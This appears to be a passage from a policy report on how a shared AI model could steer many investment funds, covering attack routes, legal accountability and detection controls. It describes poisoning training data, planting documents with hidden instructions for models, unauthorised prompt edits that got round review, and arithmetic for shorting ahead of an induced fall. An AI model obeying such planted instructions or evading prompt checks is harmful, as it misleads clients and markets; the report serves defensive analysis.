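Reputation should deter outright fraud. A vendor with 1,000 clients that each pay $200,000 a year would be risking its whole business for less than four days' revenue if it made $2 million from a secret trade. Reputation would be a weaker deterrent against a default that encourages slightly more trading, because that could earn money every day and would cause little scandal if a journalist found it.

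Clients can switch to a rival vendor, or ask two products the same question and compare the answers. But switching is expensive once a firm has built its procedures around one product, and both vendors may buy the same data.

Employees are a stronger check on changes to a model's weights than on changes to its prompt. A new version of a model passes through training, testing and release teams, so several people would have to cooperate or fail to notice the change. One person can edit a prompt, as the unauthorised change to Grok in May 2025 showed. Staff might report an instruction to promote the owner's companies, but they would be less likely to report a debt rule, since they might agree with it.

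A fund's own prompts may protect it less well than customers' prompts did in Maier and colleagues' experiment on flight recommendations. When the customer's message also asked the model to list all the flights in a neutral table and pick the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten models with publicly available weights, and from 53% to zero across two OpenAI models. But that request gave the models a criterion that the more expensive sponsored flight was bound to fail, and no comparable figure shows which share is the better investment. A fund might instead ask the model to act as its independent adviser, but a similar request in the experiment reduced sponsored recommendations only to 20.1% and 16.5%, respectively.

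### How an attacker could get in

An attacker might be an employee with a grudge or a debt, a criminal group, or a state. An employee may already have the necessary access, but the others would have to break into a vendor, corrupt a model's training, or mislead the model with false documents.

A break-in at one vendor can affect hundreds of clients. In August 2025, hackers stole access keys from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, and used them to copy records from hundreds of organisations, including several cybersecurity firms. They are not known to have changed the chatbot's answers. But an attacker who gained the ability to edit an investment vendor's prompts could change the advice given to all its clients.

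An attacker can poison training data without a break-in if the developer collects text from the public web. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough for models with up to 13 billion weights. The behaviour in that study was much simpler than a preference for certain shares, and the leading models are far larger. The attacker also can't choose when a developer will release the affected model, so poisoning is poorly suited to a quick trade and better suited to a state that can wait.

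States can influence training data openly by publishing. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, reports six studies of how governments' control of the media affects models' answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries in training text. It also cites an experiment in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Most of the state media articles in training text were presumably written for human readers, but they could still affect what a model learns about a national champion such as a state-owned bank.

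Planted documents work faster, and they can mislead models from several developers at once. Wang and Saxena review recent attacks on experimental trading systems. Rizvani and colleagues cut one system's profits with misleading headlines, and Na and colleagues corrupted the inputs of four multi-agent designs. Documents can also contain hidden instructions to the model, which still sometimes work against GPT-5 and Claude 4 generation models. None of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena examined both recorded where information came from and required a second source before acting on it, though funds' private systems may be better protected.

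### Two hoaxes

On 25 August 2000, the press-release service Internet Wire distributed a false announcement that the chief executive of Emulex, a maker of computer-networking equipment, had resigned and that the company would correct its past profits. News services repeated it, and Emulex lost $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. Mark Jakob, a former Internet Wire employee who had bet that the shares would fall, wrote the release. He made about $240,000, and the FBI arrested him within a week. When Wang and Saxena showed the release to three current AI models, all three sold their whole position.

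People fell for the Emulex hoax, but computers probably did much of the selling after a hoax in 2013. On 23 April, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by about 0.9% within minutes, a loss of roughly $136 billion, and recovered almost as fast once the news agency and the White House denied the story. Much of the selling came too quickly for people to have checked the report. Observers blamed programs that scanned the news for alarming words and programs that reacted to falling prices, but nobody has established how much each contributed.

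Those programs belonged to many firms and didn't share a model, but the false report was enough to make them sell together. The report was easy to disprove because reporters were in the White House at the time, whereas a false debt figure in a data feed might go uncorrected for days.

### Trading ahead of the move

Jakob's method is the simplest way to profit from control over other investors' trades. A trader *shorts* a share by borrowing and selling it, then buys it back after the price has fallen. An attacker who shorted $50 million of the $100 billion company's shares before a 4% fall would gain about $2 million before costs.

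The short sale would make up a tenth of a normal day's trading in the company's shares. By the square-root rule, it would push the price down by about 0.6%. The attacker would therefore sell at an average of about 0.4% below the starting price, which would cost roughly $200,000. Buying the shares back could cost as much again, leaving a profit of about $1.6 million.

The 4% fall also assumes that all the clients act, with $2 trillion in assets between them. If clients with only 1% of those assets acted, the price would fall by 0.4%. The short position would then earn $200,000, about half of what trading it could cost.

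A slow decline also exposes the attacker to the share's ordinary price movements. Over 40 days of selling, these would typically be about 13%, or more than $6 million on a $50 million position, so the attacker would lose money about four times in ten. Repeating the trade would improve the odds but leave more evidence, because brokers record who shorted which shares and when.

### Vendor and attacker compared

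| | Vendor | Insider | Outside criminal | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Prompts, data and defaults; also the weights if it is the developer | Whatever the job allows | A stolen account, or only documents that the model may read | Orders to companies at home; spies and hackers abroad; its own media |
| Duration | Months or years | Until a colleague finds the change | Probably minutes to days | Possibly years |
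| Deniability | High for a reasonable default, low for a leaked instruction | Fair, if the edit looks like a mistake | Poor once investigators trace the trades | High, since hacking is hard to attribute |
| Likely purpose | More revenue, a higher share price or an owner's politics | Money or a personal cause | Trading ahead, or extortion | Help for domestic companies, harm to foreign ones, or disruption in a crisis |

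A criminal who trades ahead of the funds needs fewer clients to act than a vendor that wants to change a company's cost of capital. The criminal profits from a temporary fall in price, which depends less on the amount sold than a lasting fall does. The criminal can also close the position before the price recovers. A vendor that wants a lasting effect has to keep steering the funds, which gives clients and employees more time to notice.

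A bidder whose takeover needs shareholders' approval, or a government that wants to block a foreign merger, could instead influence how the funds vote. Either would need that influence only briefly and wouldn't have to make a suspicious trade.

If a covert instruction is discovered, clients would have little way of knowing whether the vendor ordered it or an employee acted alone, unless they could see the vendor's internal records. The vendor can blame a rogue employee for an instruction it ordered, and an employee acting alone can hide an edit among dozens of legitimate ones.

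## Who would be answerable for the result?

Suppose a vendor's edit has led hundreds of funds to sell the same carmaker's shares, and the funds' investors have lost money. In the United States, they would first turn to the *investment adviser*, the firm that manages a fund or an individual's account for a fee. An adviser keeps its legal duties to the investors no matter whose software it buys.

### The adviser's duties

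The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, restated these duties at the start of December 2026 in its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. Under this guidance, an adviser that votes shares has a *duty of care* to understand an investor's objectives and vote in that investor's best interest, and a *duty of loyalty* to disclose all material facts, including conflicts of interest. The adviser must investigate enough to be reasonably sure that its votes don't depend on seriously wrong or incomplete information. The guidance covers only voting, but advisers have the same two duties when they trade.

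The SEC has punished firms whose faulty models affected many portfolios. In 2007 a coding error at AXA Rosenberg, a firm that picked shares by computer, disabled part of the model's risk controls. Staff found the error in 2009, and a senior manager told them to keep quiet about it. The error cost roughly 600 portfolios a total of $217 million. In 2011 the firm agreed to repay that sum and to pay a $25 million penalty, mainly because it had hidden the error.

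In January 2025, the hedge fund firm Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. Its staff had known since at least 2019 that employees could alter its trading models without approval, and one employee later altered more than a dozen. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money.

Both firms ran their own models, so they could have prevented the changes or told investors about them. An adviser that rents a vendor's product may never learn that the vendor edited the prompt. If the adviser tested the product carefully and kept monitoring the results, it has probably met its duty of care, and its investors bear the loss. The investors can't sue for damages under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that the Act gives them no such right. They would have to rely on the SEC, state law or their contract.

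### Voting less often

An adviser that follows someone else's voting advice is still responsible for the vote. EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins repeated this on 3 December and urged advisers to rely less on any single source of advice. By the same reasoning, an adviser would be responsible for votes that a shared AI model recommended.

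The SEC is partly responsible for advisers' reliance on proxy advice, which Atkins criticised. Daly acknowledged this in a 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, as head of the SEC division that oversees advisers. The SEC had indicated in letters it has since withdrawn that advisers could avoid their own conflicts of interest by outsourcing votes, and many came to treat proxy advice as legal protection.

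Under the new guidance, advisers can also limit their responsibility by voting less. With the investor's informed consent, an adviser can agree not to vote at all, to abstain every time, or to vote only on certain matters, such as mergers. It can also use *mirror voting*, which splits a fund's votes in the same proportions as the votes of the company's other shareholders. In *pass-through voting*, the fund's own investors state their preferences or choose a policy from a menu.

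The SEC aimed this part of the guidance at "passive" strategies, which it defines to include quantitative and systematic strategies as well as index funds. A fund that buys shares based on an AI model's scores might therefore qualify.

Fewer votes would then depend on a shared model, but each remaining vote would count for more. In the earlier example of a close vote, an update switched 12% of the votes. Suppose index funds that don't use the model hold a quarter of the votes and decide not to take part. The switched votes would then be 12 out of every 75 cast, or 16%. Mirror voting gives the same result, because the index funds split their votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders.

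Investors have shown little interest in mirror voting so far. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, reports that it drew 1% of selections, weighted by assets, in Vanguard's pass-through programme, compared with 38% for a policy of following the company's board. The programme grew from 82,000 investors with $9 billion to 507,000 with $151.3 billion in a year. These investors choose a policy, but somebody else has to apply it to each ballot. If a language model does this, an update could change the votes of everyone who chose the same policy, and the adviser could say that it had followed their instructions.

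### When is a vendor an adviser itself?

Under the Advisers Act, anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay is an investment adviser. A vendor that charges for recommendations to buy or sell securities seems to fit. The case is weaker for a developer whose model also writes code and translates letters, because its customers aren't paying mainly for investment advice.

A firm can qualify as an investment adviser without managing money. ISS, the largest proxy adviser, is registered as one, so the SEC can examine its records. The SEC wouldn't normally have that power over an unregistered software company.

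The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications with a general and regular circulation. The Supreme Court explained this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe kept selling investment newsletters after the SEC revoked his firm's registration because of his criminal convictions. The Court allowed this because the newsletters didn't address any reader's personal circumstances, offered disinterested commentary instead of promoting particular shares for a fee, and weren't timed to market events.

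A vendor whose product uses a fund's holdings and mandate would struggle to claim this exclusion, because the product gives personal advice. A vendor that sends every subscriber the same weekly list of scores has a much better claim. The exclusion is therefore most likely to protect the vendors with the most uniform products, which are also the most able to push many funds in one direction. A vendor that secretly favoured its own customers would not be offering disinterested commentary, but someone would have to discover the bias first.

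In 2022 the SEC asked for comments on whether index providers and sellers of model portfolios should count as advisers, but it does not appear to have issued a rule since.

### Questions from Congress

Representatives Bill Foster and Brad Sherman and five colleagues put the problem to Atkins in their letter of 23 June 2026. They noted that AI companies had so far operated largely outside securities regulation. Office of Rep. Foster lists 13 questions, including:

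- what obligations and liability developers have when their agents trade for retail investors;
- when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser;
- whether a broker keeps all its duties when a customer uses an outside agent;
- whether the SEC has studied if agents trained on similar data could herd;
- whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

The members asked for written answers by 31 July. It is unclear whether the SEC has replied, and its December guidance doesn't settle any of these questions.

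They also urged the SEC to return to a rule it proposed in 2023 on conflicts of interest in *predictive data analytics*, meaning technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. The rule would have required a broker or adviser using such technology with investors to find any conflict that put its own interests ahead of theirs, and to remove it or neutralise its effect rather than just disclose it. Industry groups objected that the definition was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others.

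The rule would have applied to a broker that adjusted its trading agent to make customers trade more. It would have done less about a vendor that used a fund's software to favour the vendor's own customers, because the rule dealt with the interests of the firm using the technology. It also wouldn't have covered accidents. If an update steers a model away from heavily indebted companies and nobody gains, there is no conflict of interest to remove.

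### Clients that act alike without knowing it

An investor that acquires more than 5% of an American listed company's voting shares must disclose the stake. Investors who act together as a *group* must combine their holdings. Suppose 30 funds each own 0.4% of a carmaker, or 12% in total, and a model they share starts recommending votes against the carmaker's board.

The 30 funds would almost certainly not be a group. Investors form a group when they act together for the purpose of buying, holding, voting or selling shares. They don't need a written agreement, but they do need to coordinate in some way, and making the same decision separately isn't enough. Funds that don't know about each other can't have a common purpose, so none of the 30 would have to report anything.

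The SEC recently examined a much more open form of cooperation. In 2021 a small fund, Engine No. 1, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board although it owned only a tiny part of the company. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street backed some of its candidates (Hunter, 2026, *SEC’s Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers*). The SEC investigated the role of the investor coalition Climate Action 100+ and published its findings on 7 October 2026 in what *SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) calls a rare "report of investigation".

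The SEC brought no charges against the three managers. But according to *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026), the report signals a risk to large passive managers' right to use Schedule 13G, a shorter disclosure form. Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk* reports that the SEC also warned investors they could face more scrutiny if they join forces to influence companies. If an organised coalition led only to a warning, a case against clients that have never communicated seems unlikely.

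The vendor is a more plausible target than its clients. Under the disclosure rules, an investor "owns" shares if it has or shares the power to vote or sell them, even through an informal arrangement. If a vendor's agents act without approval when they vote or trade for funds that together own more than 5% of a company, a regulator could argue that the vendor shares that power. The vendor would reply that each client can overrule the agent or switch it off. No court seems to have decided this question for an AI product. The vendor is also better placed than its clients to report, since it may be the only party that can add up their holdings.

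### Manipulation and intent

The main American ban on market manipulation covers trades made to raise or lower a price in order to get others to buy or sell. The general ban on securities fraud requires an intent to deceive, although most courts also accept extreme recklessness. Clients that follow a model in good faith meet neither standard, even if their combined sales crash a share's price. A developer whose update had an unexpected side effect probably doesn't either.

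The law treats a vendor differently if it trades ahead of its own clients. Capital Gains Research Bureau, an investment adviser, bought shares shortly before recommending them to about 5,000 newsletter subscribers and sold them after the price rose. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that failing to disclose this practice was fraud under the Advisers Act, and that the SEC didn't have to prove the firm intended to harm anyone. The same reasoning would cover a vendor that qualifies as an adviser and bets against a share before editing the AI model's prompt.

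Responsibility is hardest to assign when the model itself is misaligned. A model isn't a legal person, so a court would look for intent among the people who built or used it. If the model picked up a bias in training and nobody knew, there might be no manipulator. Recklessness would be easier to argue if the developer had seen the bias in tests and released the model anyway.

EU law depends less on intent. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, trades can count as manipulation if they are likely to give misleading signals about a share or fix its price at an abnormal level, and regulators can impose fines without proving intent. But a fund that sold because its adviser's software predicted a fall in the share price would have an ordinary reason for the trade, and it would be hard to show that the sale was misleading.

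### Influence without ownership

Proxy advisers are the best available test of how American law treats firms that influence companies without owning their shares. In 2020 the SEC tried to regulate their advice as solicitation, under rules meant for people who campaign for shareholders' votes. An appeals court unanimously rejected this on 1 July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Proxy Advisory Firm Limits Violate Law, DC Circuit Says* (2025). Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Decision Limits SEC Regulatory Reach Over Proxy Advisory Firms* explains that the judges took soliciting to mean trying to persuade someone to act, whereas an adviser's client has asked for the recommendation.

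An AI vendor could use the same defence, since its clients request every answer. The defence would be less convincing if the vendor had secretly biased its answers to win a particular vote, because it would then be trying to persuade its clients.

The government has since tried other laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what he called politically motivated proxy advisers, mainly over their support for diversity and environmental policies. It directed the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and the Labor Department to examine the advisers under securities, antitrust, consumer and pension law, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter* (2026). Florida, Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia have also sued ISS, but no court had ruled on their allegations by August 2026.

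On 5 August 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a letter it had sent ISS in 1987. In it, the department had said it did not intend to challenge ISS, then a new company, under antitrust law, on the understanding that ISS would advise only on voting and corporate governance. The department said it withdrew the letter because ISS now also sells consulting to companies and because ISS and Glass Lewis dominate the market. But it added that proxy advice isn't inherently a problem and that investors may lawfully vote as an adviser recommends.

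The antitrust theory behind the original letter could also apply to a shared AI model. Paul Weiss' *DOJ Withdraws 1987 Business Review Letter Issued to ISS* (2026) describes it as a *hub-and-spoke conspiracy*, in which one firm (the hub) coordinates others (the spokes) that never deal with each other directly. Suppose a vendor's model recommended votes against the board of every carmaker that planned to build more cars. If the carmakers gave in, they would produce less and could charge more, even though none had made an agreement with a rival.

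A prosecutor would still have to prove that there was an agreement. In August 2025 a federal appeals court held that Las Vegas hotels didn't unlawfully restrain competition by separately licensing the same pricing software, partly because they remained free to ignore its suggested prices. The guests who sued had by then dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another. Funds that separately buy the same AI product would have a similar defence, though it would be weaker if their agents acted without approval.

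ISS denies wrongdoing and says a firewall separates its voting advice from its consulting. Proxy advisers also argue that they only apply policies their clients choose, and the widespread use of custom policies supports this argument. An AI vendor could make the same argument, but less convincingly, because an update can change how its model interprets those policies.

The SEC's dispute with ISS shows how hard it can be to investigate steering even when the firm is registered. SEC examiners began an examination in March 2026 and asked for data on recommendations and votes. The agency issued a subpoena in July and went to court on 4 September, but had not concluded that anyone broke the law (SEC, 2026). Insurance Journal's *SEC Seeks Court Order for ISS Client Data Sought in ESG Probe* (2026) reports that the agency wants to know whether a political aim drives ISS's advice at its clients'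 expense, and that it asked for four years of records identifying those clients. ISS replies that handing over the records would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech and expose its clients to retaliation. The judge seemed reluctant to block the subpoena, according to Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*.

A regulator that suspected an AI vendor would need the same kind of records, because one client's answers wouldn't reveal a pattern across hundreds of clients. If the vendor weren't registered, the SEC couldn't examine it routinely and would have to open an investigation first. The developer might have nothing to hand over if, like Robinhood's suppliers, it had agreed not to keep the data.

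Free speech protections also limit what states can do. At least thirteen states have proposed or passed laws on proxy advisers, according to Jones Day's *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance for Proxy Advisory Industry* (2026). In August 2025 a federal judge blocked Texas from enforcing its law against ISS and Glass Lewis, as Gibson Dunn's *Texas Court Blocks Enforcement of New Texas Proxy Advisor Law* (2025) reports. A judge in Kansas blocked a law that made it more burdensome to recommend a vote against management, on the grounds of viewpoint discrimination, according to the title of Law360's *Kan. Proxy Adviser Law Blocked For Viewpoint Discrimination*. A law that made AI vendors announce every significant change, whichever companies the change helped, wouldn't single out one viewpoint, but vendors might still challenge it as compelled speech.

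These cases are an imperfect guide to how regulators would treat an AI company. Republican officials have led most of the action against proxy advisers, and they have objected mainly to the content of the advice. An AI vendor with the same market share but no reputation for supporting climate proposals might attract much less attention.

### Critical suppliers in the EU and UK

European regulators can supervise some technology companies directly because banks and funds depend on them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, the three European financial supervisors designate some suppliers as critical. They consider how many financial firms rely on a supplier, how much harm its failure would cause and how easily another company could replace it.

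Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Bloomberg and a data business of the London Stock Exchange Group. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models, but they made the list because financial firms depend on their cloud services. The supervisors revise the list every year and could add a specialist AI developer.

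Designation lets supervisors demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. But the law focuses on whether the service works and is secure. Financial firms' contracts for important functions must require the supplier to report anything that might seriously affect its ability to deliver the agreed service. A model that answers every request on time has delivered the service, even if an update has made its assessments of carmakers more pessimistic.

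The law also protects data integrity, so supervisors could probably act if a hacker changed the debt figures in a data feed. They would have much less basis for questioning a developer's own decision to retrain its model.

Similar rules took effect in Britain in January 2025, but they bind a company only after the Treasury designates it a *critical third party*. A year later the Treasury had not designated any companies, and a committee of MPs urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. A designated company would have to test its resilience and report serious incidents, including ones that damage the integrity of clients' data. Designation wouldn't give regulators a say in which shares a model favours.

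### Who has to announce a change?

American law requires credit-rating agencies registered with the SEC to promptly publish any material change to their rating methods, the reason for it, and the likelihood that it will change existing ratings. They must also publish significant errors. Clients of a shared model would need the same kind of rule, but no equivalent applies to AI developers or to vendors of stock scores.

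EU rules on published investment recommendations require a firm whose main business is producing them to summarise any change in its valuation, method or assumptions. A vendor that distributes stock scores widely in Europe might have to comply, but the rules don't cover personal advice to a single client. The vendor also might not consider a new version of the underlying model a change of method.

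The EU's AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation up to date for companies that build products on their models. A vendor could learn from the documentation that a new version exists, but the developer doesn't have to test or report how an update changed the model's assessment of indebted companies.

In the United States, a vendor that counts as an investment adviser has the clearest duty to tell every client about a change. It must disclose all material facts to its clients, and an edit that alters many recommendations is probably material. But the vendor is the first to judge what is material, and no specific rule requires notice before the change takes effect. A developer that isn't an adviser generally owes its customers only what its contracts and published policies promise, such as notice before it retires a model. An adviser that discovers a change in a vendor's product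 may have to tell its own investors, but it has no duty to warn the other funds that use the product, and it usually doesn't know which funds they are.

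## What would detect such a change or limit its effect?

The vendor can examine a change to a shared model before release, clients can test it before relying on it, and brokers and exchanges can stop the resulting orders before they move a share price. The table lists the main controls in the order they would apply.

| Control | New weights | Edited system prompt | Changed retrieval data |
|---|---|---|---|
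| Approval and logging by the vendor or developer | Yes | Yes | The vendor's own settings, but not outside documents |
| Staged release | Yes | Yes | Changes in ranking, but not in documents |
| Version pinning | Until the version retires | No | No |
| Client's replay of past decisions | Yes | Yes, if the test runs through the vendor's product | Only if the product fetches the documents again |
| Human review | Visible errors | Visible errors | Errors that a reviewer can check against the source |
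| Order limits outside the model | Large orders | Large orders | Large orders |
| Market-wide halts | Sudden, large price falls | Sudden, large price falls | Sudden, large price falls |

### Approval, logs and staged release

xAI had a review process for prompt edits in May 2025, and someone got around it. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a check that is harder to avoid. Staff store each approved prompt in a registry with its *hash*, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters even a comma. Each time an agent runs, the software computes the hash of the prompt in use and compares it with the approved one. If the two differ, the software suspends the agent and alerts staff. A separate log records every input, action and answer, and nobody can alter an entry without leaving a trace.

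This method was designed for a firm that controls its own prompts. A vendor could publish only a hash of its prompt, so clients would know when the wording had changed without seeing it.

The hash check takes little effort to run, though waiting for approval can delay an urgent repair like OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to GPT-4o's prompt. Its main weakness is that it catches only unapproved edits. If a vendor's managers try to help a customer by approving a rule against indebted companies, the hashes will still match.

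In a *staged release*, the developer or vendor limits the damage from a bad version by giving each new version to a small share of clients first and extending it to the others if nothing goes wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a stock market in which AI agents managed some of the money, and made the agents on one provider's model too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, but by only 0.19% when it served 10%. The agents were simple rule-following programs, not language models, so the ratio between these figures is more informative than their size.

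A staged release delays improvements and requires the vendor to run two versions at once. The first clients to receive the new version also learn early how it rates companies, and could use that to trade ahead of the rest. A staged release doesn't help if nobody measures the relevant behavior, as OpenAI's trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o showed.

### A detection example

Suppose an update lowers one carmaker's weight by 0.1 percentage points in every fund that uses it, while each fund's weight in the carmaker varies by about 0.5 points for ordinary reasons. Nobody could spot a reduction that small in a single fund.

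Averaging over many funds makes a shared tilt easier to see. The *standard error* measures how far an average typically strays by chance. An average tilt of two standard errors is suggestive, and one of four is very unlikely to be chance.

| What the analyst examines | Standard error, in percentage points | Tilt divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One fund | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 400 funds with independent noise | 0.5 / √400 = 0.025 | 4 |
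| 400 funds whose noise has a correlation of 0.1 | 0.5 × √(0.9/400 + 0.1) ≈ 0.16 | 0.6 |
| 200 funds on the new version against 200 on the old, same correlation | 0.5 × √(0.9/200 + 0.9/200) ≈ 0.047 | 2.1 |

Funds react to the same news, so it is unrealistic to assume that their noise is independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 in that noise hides the tilt, and adding more funds would barely help detect it.

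A staged release avoids much of this problem because the analyst can compare funds that have received the change with funds that haven't. If bad news about carmakers leads both groups to sell, it affects both averages equally and disappears when the analyst subtracts one from the other. The only noise left is specific to each fund.

A result of 2.1 standard errors occurs by chance in about one comparison in 28, so it is useful evidence if someone already suspects a tilt against the carmaker. An analyst who checked 500 companies without a prior suspicion would get about 18 false alarms. Requiring four standard errors would avoid most of them, but reaching that level would take more than 700 funds in each group.

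The vendor must also choose the groups at random. If the most eager clients upgrade first, and they already prefer technology shares to carmakers, the difference between the groups may have nothing to do with the update. The comparison also requires some clients to still be using the old version, so it can't be made when a prompt edit reaches every client with their next request.

### Who has the data?

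Clients see only their own portfolios, and developers rarely learn what their clients trade. Many large managers report their holdings to regulators every quarter, but the filings don't name the AI model behind each position.

A vendor that is also its clients' broker could run this comparison after every release, because it has the holdings, the orders and the date on which each client received the new version. But it would be checking its own product, and it would have no reason to look if it had ordered the tilt itself. An outside auditor with access to the same records could run the comparison instead. EU supervisors could also demand the records if they had designated the vendor as critical.

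No company has the trades from every platform. Kohli proposes a way to measure how similarly clients trade without any platform handing over individual records. Each platform scales its clients' trades to make them comparable and adds them up. A cryptographic method called *secure aggregation* then combines the platforms' sums, and the supervisor sees only the total, with random noise added to protect each client.

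The total is enough to measure how closely clients trade together, because its variance rises as their trades become more correlated. If 100 clients trade independently and each one's scaled trades have a variance of 1, their total has a variance of 100. If their scaled trades are identical, the total has a variance of 10,000. Dividing 100² by the variance of the total gives the effective number of independent traders, which is 100 in the first case and 1 in the second.

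In simulated data for 100,000 clients, the privacy noise changed this estimate by only about 0.2%, even under the strictest setting Kohli tested. With a few hundred funds, the same noise would probably obscure the signal. The method also measures similarity rather than a tilt. Detecting a tilt would require each platform to report separate totals for clients on the old and new versions, which Kohli didn't test.

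### Pinning and its price

Version pinning gives a client time to test a new model before using it, but it keeps only the weights unchanged. The vendor can still edit the prompt, and an error in the data feed, such as a wrong debt figure, still reaches the fund immediately.

Pinning also delays repairs. If a developer finds that a version is too harsh on indebted companies and releases a corrected one, clients who receive updates automatically lose the bias that week, while those who pinned the faulty version keep it until they switch, perhaps not until the developer retires it. A fund that pins a version therefore has to watch for news of faults in it, as well as test the next one.

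Some products offer no fixed version. When Chishti and colleagues tested Claude through its website, they could see only the model's name. A database function written with Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. But their prompts also gave varying results when repeated on the same version, so the failure could have been chance.

### Replaying past decisions

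A client can save the requests behind its past decisions and run them through a new version of the model before adopting it. Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping the cases by type of risk, setting pass marks in advance and blocking the update if any group fails. A fund might test indebted companies separately from small ones, because a single overall score could hide a large change in one group.

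Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a simple measure of how much the decisions have changed:

D = the share of cases in which the old and new versions decide differently

If a fund replays 1,000 decisions and the new version gives a different answer in 80 of them, D is 8%. The fund also needs to run the old version twice on the same cases to interpret this figure. If the old version's two runs differ in 7% of cases, a D of 8% is little evidence that the update changed the model's decisions. For a model as unstable as the ones that ran most of DX Research Group's agents, D would be very high even without an update.

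D also doesn't measure the direction of the changes. If the changes were random, about 40 of the 80 would go towards buying and about 40 towards selling, give or take 4 or 5. If 60 go towards selling, the new version is almost certainly more pessimistic.

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that D can't detect a change in an answer's content if the type of decision stays the same. D would therefore miss the tilt in the detection example, because a model that recommends holding 1.9% of a portfolio in the carmaker instead of 2.0% is still recommending that the fund hold the shares.

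The fund can compare the recommended weights instead. Both versions receive the same documents, so market noise doesn't affect the comparison, and the fund can repeat a case as often as it can afford. Suppose the recommended weight varies by 0.5 points between runs of one case. With 400 runs on each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.035 points, so a tilt of 0.1 points is 2.8 standard errors. One fund could therefore find, without anyone else's data, a tilt that it would never detect from its live portfolio.

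Checking one company this way takes 800 requests, so checking 500 would take 400,000. That would cost $20,000 at an assumed five cents per request and would still produce two or three false alarms. A large fund can afford this for every major update, but a customer of a brokerage app can't.

Votes are easier to test because a ballot item has only a few possible answers. A manager could run last spring's ballots through both versions of the model and read every item on which they disagree.

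Replays can also mislead because a newer model may have been trained on reports of what happened after the saved decision. If the carmaker later went bankrupt, the new version might advise selling because the bankruptcy was in its training data. Ang and colleagues give the same reason why nobody can fully test an AI investment system on past markets. Using recent cases reduces the problem, but there are fewer of them. Replays will also miss a bias with a narrow trigger unless one of the saved cases sets it off.

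A model can also keep making the same decisions for different reasons. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications, but on new grounds that a fraudster might exploit. They suggest converting the agent's written reasoning into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then comparing the average for recent cases with that for approved ones. In their simulation, this flagged all seven altered agents and none of the ten unaltered ones. However, the numbers were artificial and the alterations were large, so the result is little evidence of whether the method would detect a subtle change in a real model. They also caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

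Barclays has built a research system that flags AI agents about to do something risky, according to *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026). A slightly lower score for a carmaker probably wouldn't count as risky.

### Human review

Human review takes more time as more decisions need it. If an agent proposes 200 trades a day and a person spends ten minutes on each, the fund needs about 33 hours of review a day, or four to five full-time analysts. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything agents do.

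A firm could require human approval only for large orders. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, describes why the threshold is hard to choose. If it is too high, the AI acts unchecked when it matters, and if it is too low, people start approving everything without reading it. Abbas and colleagues cite research showing that experts, like novices, rely too heavily on automated suggestions. Brunnermeier adds that if the approver can't understand the AI's reasons, approval restores someone's legal responsibility but not control.

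A tilt spread over many funds is especially likely to escape detection, because each fund's share of it falls below any sensible threshold. Funds also have little reason to look harder. In the earlier example, a small tilt towards one company cost a €100 million fund €10,000 in a year, and paying an analyst to find it could easily cost more. If 1,000 such funds each decided not to look, they would lose €10 million a year between them. Abbas and colleagues argue that anyone weighing the cost of review should count the harm to everyone a failure affects, but a fund has no commercial reason to count other funds' losses.

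### Limits on orders

Trading limits enforced by ordinary software work regardless of what caused an order, and in Wang and Saxena's simulation they helped to prevent crashes. A limit on speed also gives people time to notice a fault. In the earlier example, funds owned $3 billion of a company's shares and an update led them to sell $2 billion. If each fund could sell no more than a tenth of its original position a day, the sale would take about a week. A developer that reacted after three days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would interrupt the sale after about $900 million. But the limit would also delay a fund that had a good reason to sell.

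Kohli tested three limits of this general kind:

- Spreading each trade over five days made the worst five-day market falls caused by the agents 24% smaller.
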